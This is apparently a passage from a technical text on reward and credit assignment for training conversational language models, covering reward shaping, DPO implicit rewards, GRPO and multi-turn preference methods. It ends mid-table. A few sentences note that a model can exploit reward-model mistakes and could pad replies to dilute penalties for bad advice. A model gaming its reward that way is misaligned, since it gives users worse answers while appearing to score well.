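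### Strategy first, wording second

Xu and colleagues built GOPO, a customer service system that trains one agent to choose skills and another to write the reply. The second agent loses reward if its text strays too far in meaning from the chosen skills. On a shopping dataset, GOPO scored 7.7% higher than PPO on the researchers' own measure of task success. On MultiWOZ, a public benchmark, the gain was only 0.6%.

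The planner's own reward measures how closely its skills match a reference sequence prepared in advance by a "teacher". A strategy better than the teacher's would receive less of this reward, so the reward does little to steer the planner towards one.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, object that a strategy label can't distinguish between good and bad wordings of the same strategy. Their method, CSTPO, gives each its own share of the credit:

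Q(x, k, u) − V(x) = [U(x, k) − V(x)] + [Q(x, k, u) − U(x, k)]

x is the situation, k is the strategy and u is the wording. V and Q are the usual state and action values, and U is the expected return once the assistant has chosen a strategy but not yet the words. Suppose V is 5, and U is 7 if the assistant chooses to ask a question. If one wording of the question has a Q of 8 and another has a Q of 6, the credit for the strategy is +2 in both cases, while the credit for the wording is +1 for the first and −1 for the second.

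CSTPO estimates these values by saving the state of a simulated user partway through a conversation. From that point, it tries several strategies, each in several wordings, and continues every version to the end. A strategy's value is the average over its wordings. Testing three strategies with two wordings each requires five extra continuations, which limits how often the method can do this. With CSTPO, a model with 14 billion parameters performed about as well as planners based on GPT-5.5 in emotional support, persuasion and price negotiation. The language model DeepSeek both played the users and judged the results.

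The simulator classifies each message from the assistant as one of three fixed acts: influencing the user, eliciting information or being social. Only messages classified as influencing can change the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. But the question "Do you owe anything soon?" could make reader B reconsider the investment before the assistant gives any advice. If the simulator classifies it as eliciting information, the assistant gets no credit for that effect.

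### Planning in a space of meanings

Another approach keeps the text of each candidate reply but plans with numbers that represent its meaning. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, start from a turn-level MDP and observe that planning in text is slow, because a language model has to write out every imagined exchange. Their system, SCOPE, does most of the work without generating text:

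1. A language model proposes five replies.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of 4,096 numbers, which is a point in "semantic space". Adding a candidate reply moves the point, and SCOPE represents the reply by that movement.
3. Small networks, trained on recorded chats, predict how the user's answer would move the point again, and then how the assistant's next reply would.
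4. A reward model scores the points along the way.
5. A tree search repeats the prediction and scoring many times, spending more effort on promising replies, and picks the reply with the highest estimated return.

SCOPE took 0.18 seconds to simulate one conversation, while an ordinary tree search that generates text took 16.63 seconds. With one second of planning per turn, SCOPE earned more reward than the ordinary search did with 70 seconds.

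With a language model playing the user, the researchers tested two rewards over five turns, low harmfulness and long user replies, which they treat as a sign of engagement. On everyday conversation starters, three seconds of planning drew 148 more tokens from the user than choosing replies at random did, and looking one step ahead drew 37 more. Length would be a poor reward for the savings conversation, because the most useful thing reader B could write, "I owe it next month", is only five words long.

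Chen and colleagues prove that planning in semantic space selects the same replies as planning in text if the predictions are exact and every conversation maps to its own point in that space. They acknowledge that real embeddings may lose information. Even when each conversation has a separate point, a network tends to give nearby points similar values. SCOPE takes its embeddings from Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect unsafe content. Those embeddings may separate threats from pleasantries well but place "I owe it next month" close to "I owe it next year".

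SCOPE also can't choose a reply that the language model hasn't generated. If the model generates a clarifying question 1% of the time, five independent samples will include one only about 5% of the time. SCOPE generates its candidates with a method that favours variety, which should improve the odds.

### Harm in the choice of words

Differences in wording can matter even when the act and the facts stay the same. Chen and colleagues used SCOPE to evaluate replies to a question about favourite Hollywood actors, with a reward for long user replies. "I'm a big fan of Tom Hanks and Emma Stone!" had an estimated value of 3.27, while a plainer sentence naming the same two people had 2.93. With the harmfulness reward and a question about love at first sight, a reply mentioning a "strong, intense connection" scored −0.3, and one about getting to know someone first scored −0.12. Both of these replies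 give an opinion, so they might get the same label in a list of dialogue acts. The values are SCOPE's predictions, and the researchers note that phrases like "strong, intense connection" don't necessarily lead to harmful conversations.

The stakes are higher in the savings conversation. "An index fund is a good choice for money you won't need for five years" and "An index fund is a good choice for your savings" are both recommendations, but only the first gives reader B a reason to stop. Suppose the wording model includes the condition 90% of the time. If a recommendation is worth 8 with the condition and −12 without it, the average value of "recommend" is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12, or 6. A planner that chooses by label alone will pick "recommend" over general caution, which is worth 5, and one in ten of its recommendations will leave out the condition.

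The full turn-level MDP doesn't have this problem, because it treats the two sentences as separate actions with separate values. The planner gives them the same label, so it can't distinguish between them. DialogXpert trains only the choice of act, so training can't correct the careless wording. CSTPO also trains the wording, so it could learn to include the condition if some simulated users are like reader B and the final score reflects what happens to them.

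## Rewards for single tokens and rewards for whole replies

A reward model usually gives one score to a finished reply, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Some researchers therefore try to give every token its own reward, while others argue that one score per reply is enough. The two approaches are easy to compare within a single reply because the only change from one token to the next is that the text gets longer.

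### Many ways to split a score

Suppose reader B has mentioned the debt and asks again whether to buy the index fund. The assistant could write "Of course." or "Of course not." The two replies start with the same two tokens but have opposite meanings. Say the reward model gives −6 to "Of course." and 6 to "Of course not."

To turn these scores into token rewards, choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every unfinished reply s. Set Φ to zero at the user's message and at the end of every reply. Given any token reward r, we can then define another:

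r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the text after adding token a. The potentials cancel over a whole reply, as the intermediate scores did in Bowling and colleagues' reward, so the total stays the same when γ = 1. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses the same cancellation to spread a conversation's score over its turns.

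There are infinitely many potentials to choose from, and each gives a different split. Here are three:

| Split | Reply | "Of" | "course" | "not" | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | Of course not. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| | Of course. | 0 | 0 | – | −6 | −6 |
| Expected score as potential | Of course not. | −3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| | Of course. | −3 | 0 | – | −3 | −6 |
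| Arbitrary potential | Of course not. | 100 | 0 | −100 | 6 | 6 |
| | Of course. | 100 | 0 | – | −106 | −6 |

The middle split assumes that the model always follows "Of" with "course", and then writes "not" a quarter of the time. The expected score after "Of course" is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 6, or −3. If the model's replies to this message score 0 on average, starting with "Of" lowers the expected score by 3 points and adding "not" raises it by 9.

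Any two token-level reward functions that give each reply the same total differ only by potential-based shaping. Let Φ(s) be the difference between their running totals at s. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each unfinished text s, so Φ(s) has a single value, and the two rewards for the token that turns s into s′ differ by exactly Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Comparisons between whole replies can't show which split is right, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the totals, and "Of course not." leads by 12 points in all three splits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same preferences. They add that the ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in use. That condition holds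 for anyone who only wants the best policy, because Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But anyone who read the −100 as a sign that "not" is a harmful word, or used it as a token-level penalty, would be badly misled.

The *advantage* of a token, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. It is the same in every split. In the arbitrary split, the reward is −100 for "not" and 6 for the full stop after it, a total of −94. The reward for stopping after "Of course" is −106, so "not" is still better by 12. Scores for whole replies therefore determine how much each token helps under a given policy, but not the token's own reward.

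### Reading token rewards off a trained model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the known solution to the RLHF problem with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

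r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and adjust the model until the formula predicts people's choices.

This derivation treats the reply as one action. But the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a DPO model also assigns a number to each token, β log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]. Rafailov and colleagues call this an implicit reward and prove that, for the optimal policy, it equals:

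r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

V\* is the optimal value, including the drift penalty. The implicit reward is therefore a shaped version of r, with V\* as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every family of equivalent token rewards has a member of this form. DPO picks the member in which each token's reward is its advantage. It can't recover the "true" token rewards, because comparisons don't contain them.

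For example, let β be 10 and suppose π₀ writes "not" after "Of course" 25% of the time. The optimal policy raises this to about 53%. The implicit reward is 10 × log(0.525 / 0.25), or 7.4, for "not" and −4.6 for stopping, so the gap is again 12 points.

The average of the two, weighted by π₀'s probabilities, is −1.6. This average can never be positive. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO training often makes the model less likely to write even the replies that people preferred. A negative implicit reward therefore indicates a bad token only if the alternatives at the same point have higher rewards.

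To test whether the token rewards are informative, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model on summaries of Reddit posts. One post came from a job applicant who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. They altered a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was in management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. They describe this as qualitative evidence, and inserted errors are an easy case because particular words are wrong. But if the assistant recommends the fund without asking reader B about debts, every word may be accurate. The mistake is an omission, and the only token that can be penalized for it is the one that ends the reply.

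The implicit rewards can also guide a search for better replies. Rafailov and colleagues kept the five most promising partial summaries at each step instead of one, which raised the win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search was selecting summaries whose rewards were mistakenly high.

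### Training on token rewards

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) go further in *DPO Meets PPO* and use the implicit rewards to train a second model. They first argue for token rewards theoretically. Suppose the vocabulary has A tokens, each reply is H tokens long, and each token's reward is the log of the probability that some powerful model gives it. Suppose also that this model gives at least one reply a probability of A^(−ξ) or more. A learner that sees only whole-reply scores may have to try all A^H replies to find the best one. With token rewards, it needs to try at most about A^(ξ+1). For a vocabulary of 10 tokens, replies of length 20 and ξ = 2, that is about 1,000 replies instead of 10²⁰.

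The saving is possible because log probabilities are never positive. Once the running total falls below the log of 1%, no continuation can bring it back up, so the learner can discard every reply with that opening. But this only works for the split that Zhong and colleagues chose. If the same totals arrive at the last token, the learner has to try 10²⁰ replies in the token-level MDP too. In the "Of course not." example, a poor running total recovers at the third token. The argument shows that a good split is valuable, but comparisons between whole replies don't show which split is good.

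Zhong and colleagues use a DPO model to split the reward among tokens. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token its implicit reward from that model and adds a reward model's score at the end of the reply. It then trains with PPO, which uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each unfinished reply. They tested RTO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, along with variants that give the rewards at different points. The figures are percentage win rates on two benchmarks of general user requests, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style).

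| Method | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The reward model's score, at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Implicit rewards at each token, plus a reward model's score at the end | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's token rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | RTO's rewards, all paid at the end of the reply | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | As RTO, but with the sum of the implicit rewards subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

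RTO and DDPO give any particular reply the same total reward, so they have the same optimal policies. Their different results must come from how well PPO learns with each. In RS-PPO, the implicit rewards cancel out over each reply, so they are pure shaping. RS-PPO performs about as well as RTO. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because the PPO run used a different, larger reward model. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

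*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes another way to split a score, called RED. Each token receives the change in the reward model's score when it is added to the text. This is shaping with the score of the unfinished reply as the potential. If the reward model scores the unfinished "Of course" at −6 and "Of course not" at 6, "not" receives 12 points. But reward models are usually trained on finished replies, so their scores for fragments may mean little.

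*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses open-ended tasks such as medical advice. A frozen copy of the starting model judges whether a reply meets each criterion in a list. The method then estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict and divides the score in proportion. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, to 44.5, from 39.5 with equal credit for every token. It also matched the equal-credit method's performance in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. Dividing the score by two cruder measures of influence gave results of 38.7 and 38.0, slightly below equal credit.

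Splits of this kind are not potential-based shaping, because a token's share depends on text that comes after it. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which divides the score first among sentences and then among their tokens, has the same property. This can cause errors when an algorithm credits each token only with the rewards from that point on, as Zhang and colleagues' does. Suppose two replies share an opening. One scores 6 points, with 5 assigned to the opening, and the other scores 4, with 1 assigned to the opening. Where they diverge, the better reply has 1 point to come and the worse one has 3, so training at that point favours the worse reply. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits outweighed any such errors in their tests, but the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover their method.

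When there are several rewards, it can also matter which tokens receive each one. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two methods that compute the same advantage for each reward and differ only in which tokens receive it. Directing each reward to the tokens that affect it gave the best average on all three tasks and with all six models. One reward checks the format of tool calls and depends on only a few tags, so spreading it evenly sends most of it to tokens that don't affect it.

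### Why one score can be enough

REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that raises the probability of replies with above-average scores, makes no attempt to split the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes its update as:

(R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

R is the score of the whole reply, b is the baseline, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make a token more likely. Every token gets the same multiplier, so "Of" receives as much credit as "not". He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that an update that uses only the reply's score is still correct on average, whatever the true token rewards are. They call this result the trajectory policy gradient theorem.

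The proof has three steps:

1. The ideal multiplier for a token is its action value Q(s, a), the expected reward from that token onwards.
2. Adding the rewards of earlier tokens doesn't change the average update. Those rewards are the same whichever token comes next, and Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.
3. Earlier and later rewards add up to the score of the whole reply, so the score of one sampled reply is an unbiased estimate of the multiplier.

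The theorem assumes that a reply's score is the sum of its token rewards. When the state contains the whole text so far, any score meets this condition, because the last token's reward can be the whole score and the other rewards can be zero. The theorem therefore applies to any way of scoring replies, including those that account for how a word like "not" can reverse everything before it. Finding the true token rewards is also less important, since every way of splitting the score among the tokens gives the same average update.

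The estimate can still be very noisy. In the example, the correct multiplier for "Of" is −3, but a sampled reply gives either 6 or −6, with a standard deviation of 5.2. A quarter of the samples push "Of" in the wrong direction, so training has to average over many replies.

A nearly optimal way to reduce the noise, derived by He and colleagues, is to give each token its own baseline, the expected score given the text before it. For "not", the credit is then 6 − (−3) = 9, the same as in the middle split of the first table. Shaping and better baselines thus lead to the same token credit. Algorithms that use one baseline for the whole reply, such as REINFORCE, lack this improvement.

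PPO trains a critic to estimate those expected scores. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), VinePPO instead stops at points within a reply, has the model finish it several times from each point, and averages the scores. It did better than ordinary PPO on two sets of maths problems. But sampling ten continuations from each position in a 200-token reply would mean generating 2,000 more endings, and He and colleagues, who propose a similar method, suggest sampling only at selected positions.

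They predict that such methods, and PPO with a good critic, could outperform algorithms with a single baseline. The evidence for dialogue is mixed. REINFORCE beat PPO in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, which suggests that a poor critic can do more harm than good.

He and colleagues also ask whether methods like RTO gain from working at the level of tokens or from using extra information. The RTO experiments indicate that both matter. DDPO uses the same implicit rewards but gives them all at the end of the reply, and it does much worse on both benchmarks. But RTO's useful placement of rewards on individual tokens comes from a DPO model, which has already learned from the comparisons which continuations are promising.

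### Learning from replies by an older model

The case for whole-reply scores assumes that the replies come from the model under training. In practice, there is usually a small mismatch, because developers generate replies with software built for speed and train with different software, which computes slightly different probabilities. They also make several updates from one batch of replies, so the later updates use text from an outdated version of the model.

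The standard correction multiplies each reply's score by π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where π is the current model and μ is the one that wrote the reply. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so it can become very large or very small. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model, the ratio is about 21,000.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* why algorithms can correct each token separately instead. Write the ratio for token t as 1 + δₜ. When the δs are small:

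(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δₙ) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Replacing the product with the sum gives an objective with a separate correction for each token. This token objective is a first-order approximation of the objective for whole replies, and the goal is still the expected score of the reply. The approximation is close with 100 tokens and δ = 0.001, where the product is 1.105 and the sum is 1.1. It is far off in the example with 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, where the product is 21,000 and the sum is 11.

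The approximation is good only if the generating and training software compute nearly the same probabilities and the model that wrote the replies is not too outdated. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They ran the generating software at lower numerical precision to make the test harder.

When each batch was used for a single update, the basic algorithm with the token corrections was the most stable and had the best results. Without the correction for the software mismatch, training quickly collapsed. When each batch was used for several updates, training also required clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far. In models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change the route, so the original routes also had to be kept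 throughout these updates. This meant training a slightly different policy from the intended one.

The mathematics of the approximation doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so it also applies to conversation. But the experiments used answers that were either right or wrong. Training can also fail because a reward model makes mistakes, which the model being trained can exploit even when training is stable.

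### Is it a bandit in disguise?

*RL in Name Only?* argues that the token-level MDP reduces to a bandit. This argument depends on two assumptions: that the state is just the prompt followed by the model's own tokens, and that the algorithm divides credit for the final score equally among those tokens.

The main target is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that became popular with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies and gives every token in reply i the same advantage:

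Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of five answers to a maths problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so tokens in correct answers get a weight of 1.22 and tokens in wrong answers get −0.82. If we leave out the drift penalty and assume that clipping has no effect, the update only makes correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, with one weight for each group. This is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers after a checker has sorted them. The researchers' version, filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, gives both groups equal weight.

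They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, GRPO | GSM8K, filtered fine-tuning | Countdown, GRPO | Countdown, filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 55.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
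| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 83.5 | 56.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 82.4 | 83.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | 91.5 | – | – |

The results are mostly close, though GRPO leads by more than five points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. PPO, which uses separate value estimates, scored 81.9 and 91.8 on GSM8K with the two largest models, so finer credit assignment showed no benefit there. A reward model gives graded scores, so the update is no longer filtering, but it is still a form of weighted imitation.

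The paper also attributes the growing length of replies during training to equal credit. GRPO divides each reply's update by the number of tokens in the reply. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.0082 per token, and one of 400 tokens gets only 0.0020, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors shorter ones. In the Countdown experiment, wrong answers got shorter at first and then longer, while the length of correct ones changed little. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone did not make replies longer.

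However, the bias comes from dividing by length, not from treating the reply as one action. The REINFORCE update above also gives every token the same multiplier, but it adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the division lowered performance, and they note that the update then no longer corresponds to the expected score of the reply. In a conversation, an assistant could use the division to reduce the penalty for bad advice by padding the reply.

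Giving every token in a reply equal credit, as GRPO does, is a choice of algorithm, not a property of the MDP. PPO, VinePPO and RTO use the same states, actions and transitions as GRPO but give different tokens different credit.

The point about states is stronger, since choosing tokens one at a time can't achieve anything that choosing the whole reply at once couldn't. The token-level MDP therefore has the same optimal replies as a bandit, but an algorithm can learn them differently. In a maze with no element of chance, a planner could likewise write down every move in advance, but estimating the value of each junction still makes it much easier to find the way out.

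This equivalence holds only if the model alone adds to the text. Once the user can answer, the best second reply depends on what they say, so the argument doesn't cover training over several turns, even if the algorithm still gives every token equal credit.

### What the choice of level leaves unchanged

Within one reply, token-level and whole-reply rewards can represent the same preferences, so the choice between them mainly affects how noisy the updates are and how stable training is.

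Some methods can still change which replies score highest. RTO adds the implicit rewards to the reward model's score, so a reply that the reward model ranks second may have the highest total. RS-PPO avoids this by subtracting them again. GRPO's division by length also changes the objective, though less visibly. Developers who want better credit assignment without changing the goal therefore need to check that the added rewards cancel over each reply and that no token's reward depends on later text.

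Splitting the score correctly among tokens also passes on any errors in the score. If labelers prefer confident answers and reader B hasn't mentioned any debts, "Of course." may score higher than a question about them. The tokens of the confident answer will then get higher advantages, and a more efficient algorithm will train the model to give that answer after fewer updates.

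## Rewards for one reply and rewards for a whole conversation

In a turn-level MDP, the user writes a message after each reply, so the value of a reply is an average over the messages that could follow it and depends on how the assistant responds to each one.

Within a single reply, DPO's implicit rewards add up to the reply's score, apart from a constant for each prompt, because each token leads to one known next state. Gao and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't extend to conversations, where the next state depends partly on chance. A conversation may end well because the assistant replied well or because the user was easy to help, and the assistant's token probabilities can't separate the two.

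The transition probabilities are also unknown. Nobody can write down how likely each user is to mention a debt, as they could the rule for appending a token. Training over several turns therefore needs recorded conversations, live users or a simulator.

### Why raters undervalue questions

A rater who compares first replies to the savings message has to imagine what answer the clarifying question would get and how the assistant would use it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues that this is very hard without seeing the rest of the conversation. A rater who pictures reader A will think the question wastes a turn. The question's value also depends on the assistant, because asking it is useless if the assistant ignores the answer.

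Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often guess what a user meant. They propose "double-turn" preferences, in which annotators answer the assistant's question and read its second reply before choosing. If a direct answer and a question do equally well, the direct answer is preferred.

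They tested the idea with simulated users on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. After teaching three models to ask clarifying questions, they compared two ways of choosing the better questions for further training. One used a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The other, double-turn preferences, used the share of simulated users who ended up with the right answer. On Llama 3, the single-turn reward model lowered F1, a measure of how well the answers match the expected ones, from 31.5 to 30.9, while double-turn preferences raised it to 36.5. The reward model raised F1 by 2.4 points on Llama 2 and 0.7 on Gemma, while double-turn preferences raised it by 6.9 and 5.1.

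All these systems asked a question every time, so the comparison shows that single-turn scores poorly distinguish useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't test whether the scores favour answers over questions. GPT-4 played the users in the tests and had the expected answer when it responded to the question. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, but weaker hints may have remained. These hints could help explain why asking a question improved Llama 2's results from 25.4 to 38.3 even when the user's original question had only one reading.

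### A reward used as if nothing followed

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons between single replies and then use it for an assistant that holds long conversations. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) ask how to interpret the reward model's score. If the score is a reward in the MDP sense, the assistant should maximise its sum over the conversation. Standard fine-tuning instead maximises the score of each reply separately, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

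The data can't justify this choice of discount factor γ. When each comparison covers one reply, the Bradley-Terry formula includes no later rewards, so the same reward function fits the data equally well whatever γ is. But changing γ often changes which policy is optimal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a choice by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best one available:

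P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[A\*(h, y₁) − A\*(h, y₂)]))

Here A\*(h, y) is the advantage of reply y after history h under the optimal policy. It is 0 for the best reply and negative for the others. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so training is the same and only the meaning of the learned number changes. Because A\* already includes everything expected to follow, picking the reply with the highest advantage at each turn is optimal for the whole conversation, so setting γ to 0 does no harm.

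Their example is a walk to a goal in which the walker loses one point per step. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both lose 2 points, so a person who compared only the summed rewards would have no preference. The regret is 0 for the first path and 4 for the second, because the walker also has to walk the two steps back. In an earlier study by the same group, the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than the model based on summed rewards.

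Whether standard fine-tuning is short-sighted therefore depends on what its raters considered when they judged each reply. If they valued a question for everything it was likely to reveal, the assistant can choose replies that serve the whole conversation without looking ahead. But raters would have to predict both the user's answer and the best possible response to it, and the assistant being trained may not be capable of that response. Knox and colleagues ran their experiments on computer-generated preferences in small grid worlds, so their results don't establish which model describes people who rate dialogue.

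The distinction also matters when a developer adds up a reward model's scores over several turns. This is safe with exact advantages, because the best choice always scores 0 and extra turns can't raise the total. But a learned score contains an arbitrary constant. Suppose a conversation with one reply scores 1, and a conversation with two replies scores −0.5 and then 1. The shorter conversation has the higher total, 1 against 0.5. Adding 1 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences between replies, but it gives the longer conversation the higher total, 2.5 against 2.

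In the grid worlds, this kind of error made agents avoid the end of the task if a loop earned a positive total reward, and hurry towards it if the total was negative. Adding comparisons that include steps after the end, where the reward is always 0, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

### Preferences as a game between policies

A more direct remedy is to have raters compare finished conversations. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the main algorithm in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, learns from these comparisons without assuming that the raters' choices follow a reward function.

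Pooled preferences may not fit any reward. Imagine three raters who have read three conversations about the savings question, which turn on a direct answer, general caution and a clarifying question. The first rater ranks them in that order. The second prefers caution, then the question, then the answer, and the third prefers the question, then the answer, then caution. Two of the three prefer the answer to caution, two prefer caution to the question, and two prefer the question to the answer. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. MTPO handles it as follows:

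1. **Compare conversations.** The assistant holds two conversations from the same opening message, and a rater picks the better one. A preference model learns the probability P(x ≻ x′) that a rater prefers conversation x to x′.

2. **Compare policies.** P(π ≻ π′) is the average of that probability when policy π produces one conversation and policy π′ the other. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

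   π\* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The game is symmetric, so both players end up with the same policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the circle above, that policy picks each approach a third of the time.

3. **Value each reply against a rival.** Q(h, y) is the expected chance that the finished conversation beats one by π′, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Policy π continues from history h, but π′ starts again from the opening message. If the assistant has already told reader B to buy the fund, even a perfect correction has a low value, because the rival may never have made the mistake.

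4. **Update the policy.** The current policy serves as its own rival, and its probabilities change according to:

   π_new(y | h) ∝ μ(y | h)^(αη) · π(y | h)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(h, y))

   μ is the starting model, α sets the drift penalty and η is the step size. Ignoring the penalty and taking η = 1, two equally likely replies with winning chances of 0.7 and 0.5 move to probabilities of about 55% and 45%.

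5. **Repeat.** With the drift penalty the equilibrium is unique, and the paper proves that the policy converges to it. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1) after t rounds.

The proof assumes exact values for every state, but no network can compute these when almost every conversation history is new. The practical version estimates the values with a critic that outputs one value per turn.

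For comparison, the researchers built a multi-turn version of RLHF. It learns a Bradley-Terry reward for finished conversations, then maximises that reward with the same update as MTPO. The reward stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas the opponent in MTPO improves along with the policy.

### Teaching a student and selling a car

In the Education Dialogue experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model but is not told whether the student learns best from discussion, lectures or practical activities. Gemini Ultra wrote the sample conversations and supplied the preferences. The researchers trained small T5 models on this data, and Gemini then judged 1,000 conversations per comparison. For the single-turn baseline, Gemini had compared individual replies, taking into account their effect on the whole conversation. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that uses a blend of the current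 policy and the starting model.

| Comparison | Wins with 770 million parameters | Wins with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | more than 93% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

A stronger baseline continued the conversation from each of two replies to the end before choosing between them. When a smaller model judged the results, multi-turn RLHF still beat this baseline in 59.2% of comparisons, and MTPO-τ beat it in 63.4%. The researchers suggest that the baseline's labels go out of date because they reflect how the assistant used to continue the conversation. Gemini supplied the preferences and judged the main results, so the experiment measures how well the models learned to match Gemini's preferences, not whether people would learn more from the models.

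Car Dealer has an explicit reward, the price at which the dealer sells the car. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward averaged 58.4. MTPO averaged 57.1, although it learned only which of two conversations was preferable. When trained on a prepared set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model, so circular preferences can't explain MTPO's lead over RLHF. The researchers suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

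### Working out which turn mattered

MTPO needs a critic to estimate the value of each turn. REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, replaces the critic with pairs of conversations:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. From that transcript h, the model writes two replies, y and y′, and each conversation continues to the end.
3. A reward model scores both conversations. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of Q(h, y) − Q(h, y′).
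4. Training adjusts the model so that the following quantity matches that difference as closely as possible:

(1/η) · (log[π_new(y | h) / π(y | h)] − log[π_new(y′ | h) / π(y′ | h)])

If the conversations score 6 and 2 and η is 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of y over y′ by about 1.5. A single pair can be misleading because the simulated user may have been more helpful in one continuation, but these errors tend to cancel over many pairs.

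The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama simulating the user. The table gives each system's win rate against the original 8-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-4. REFUEL builds on REBEL, a single-turn method.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
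| REBEL, last reply only, recorded history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
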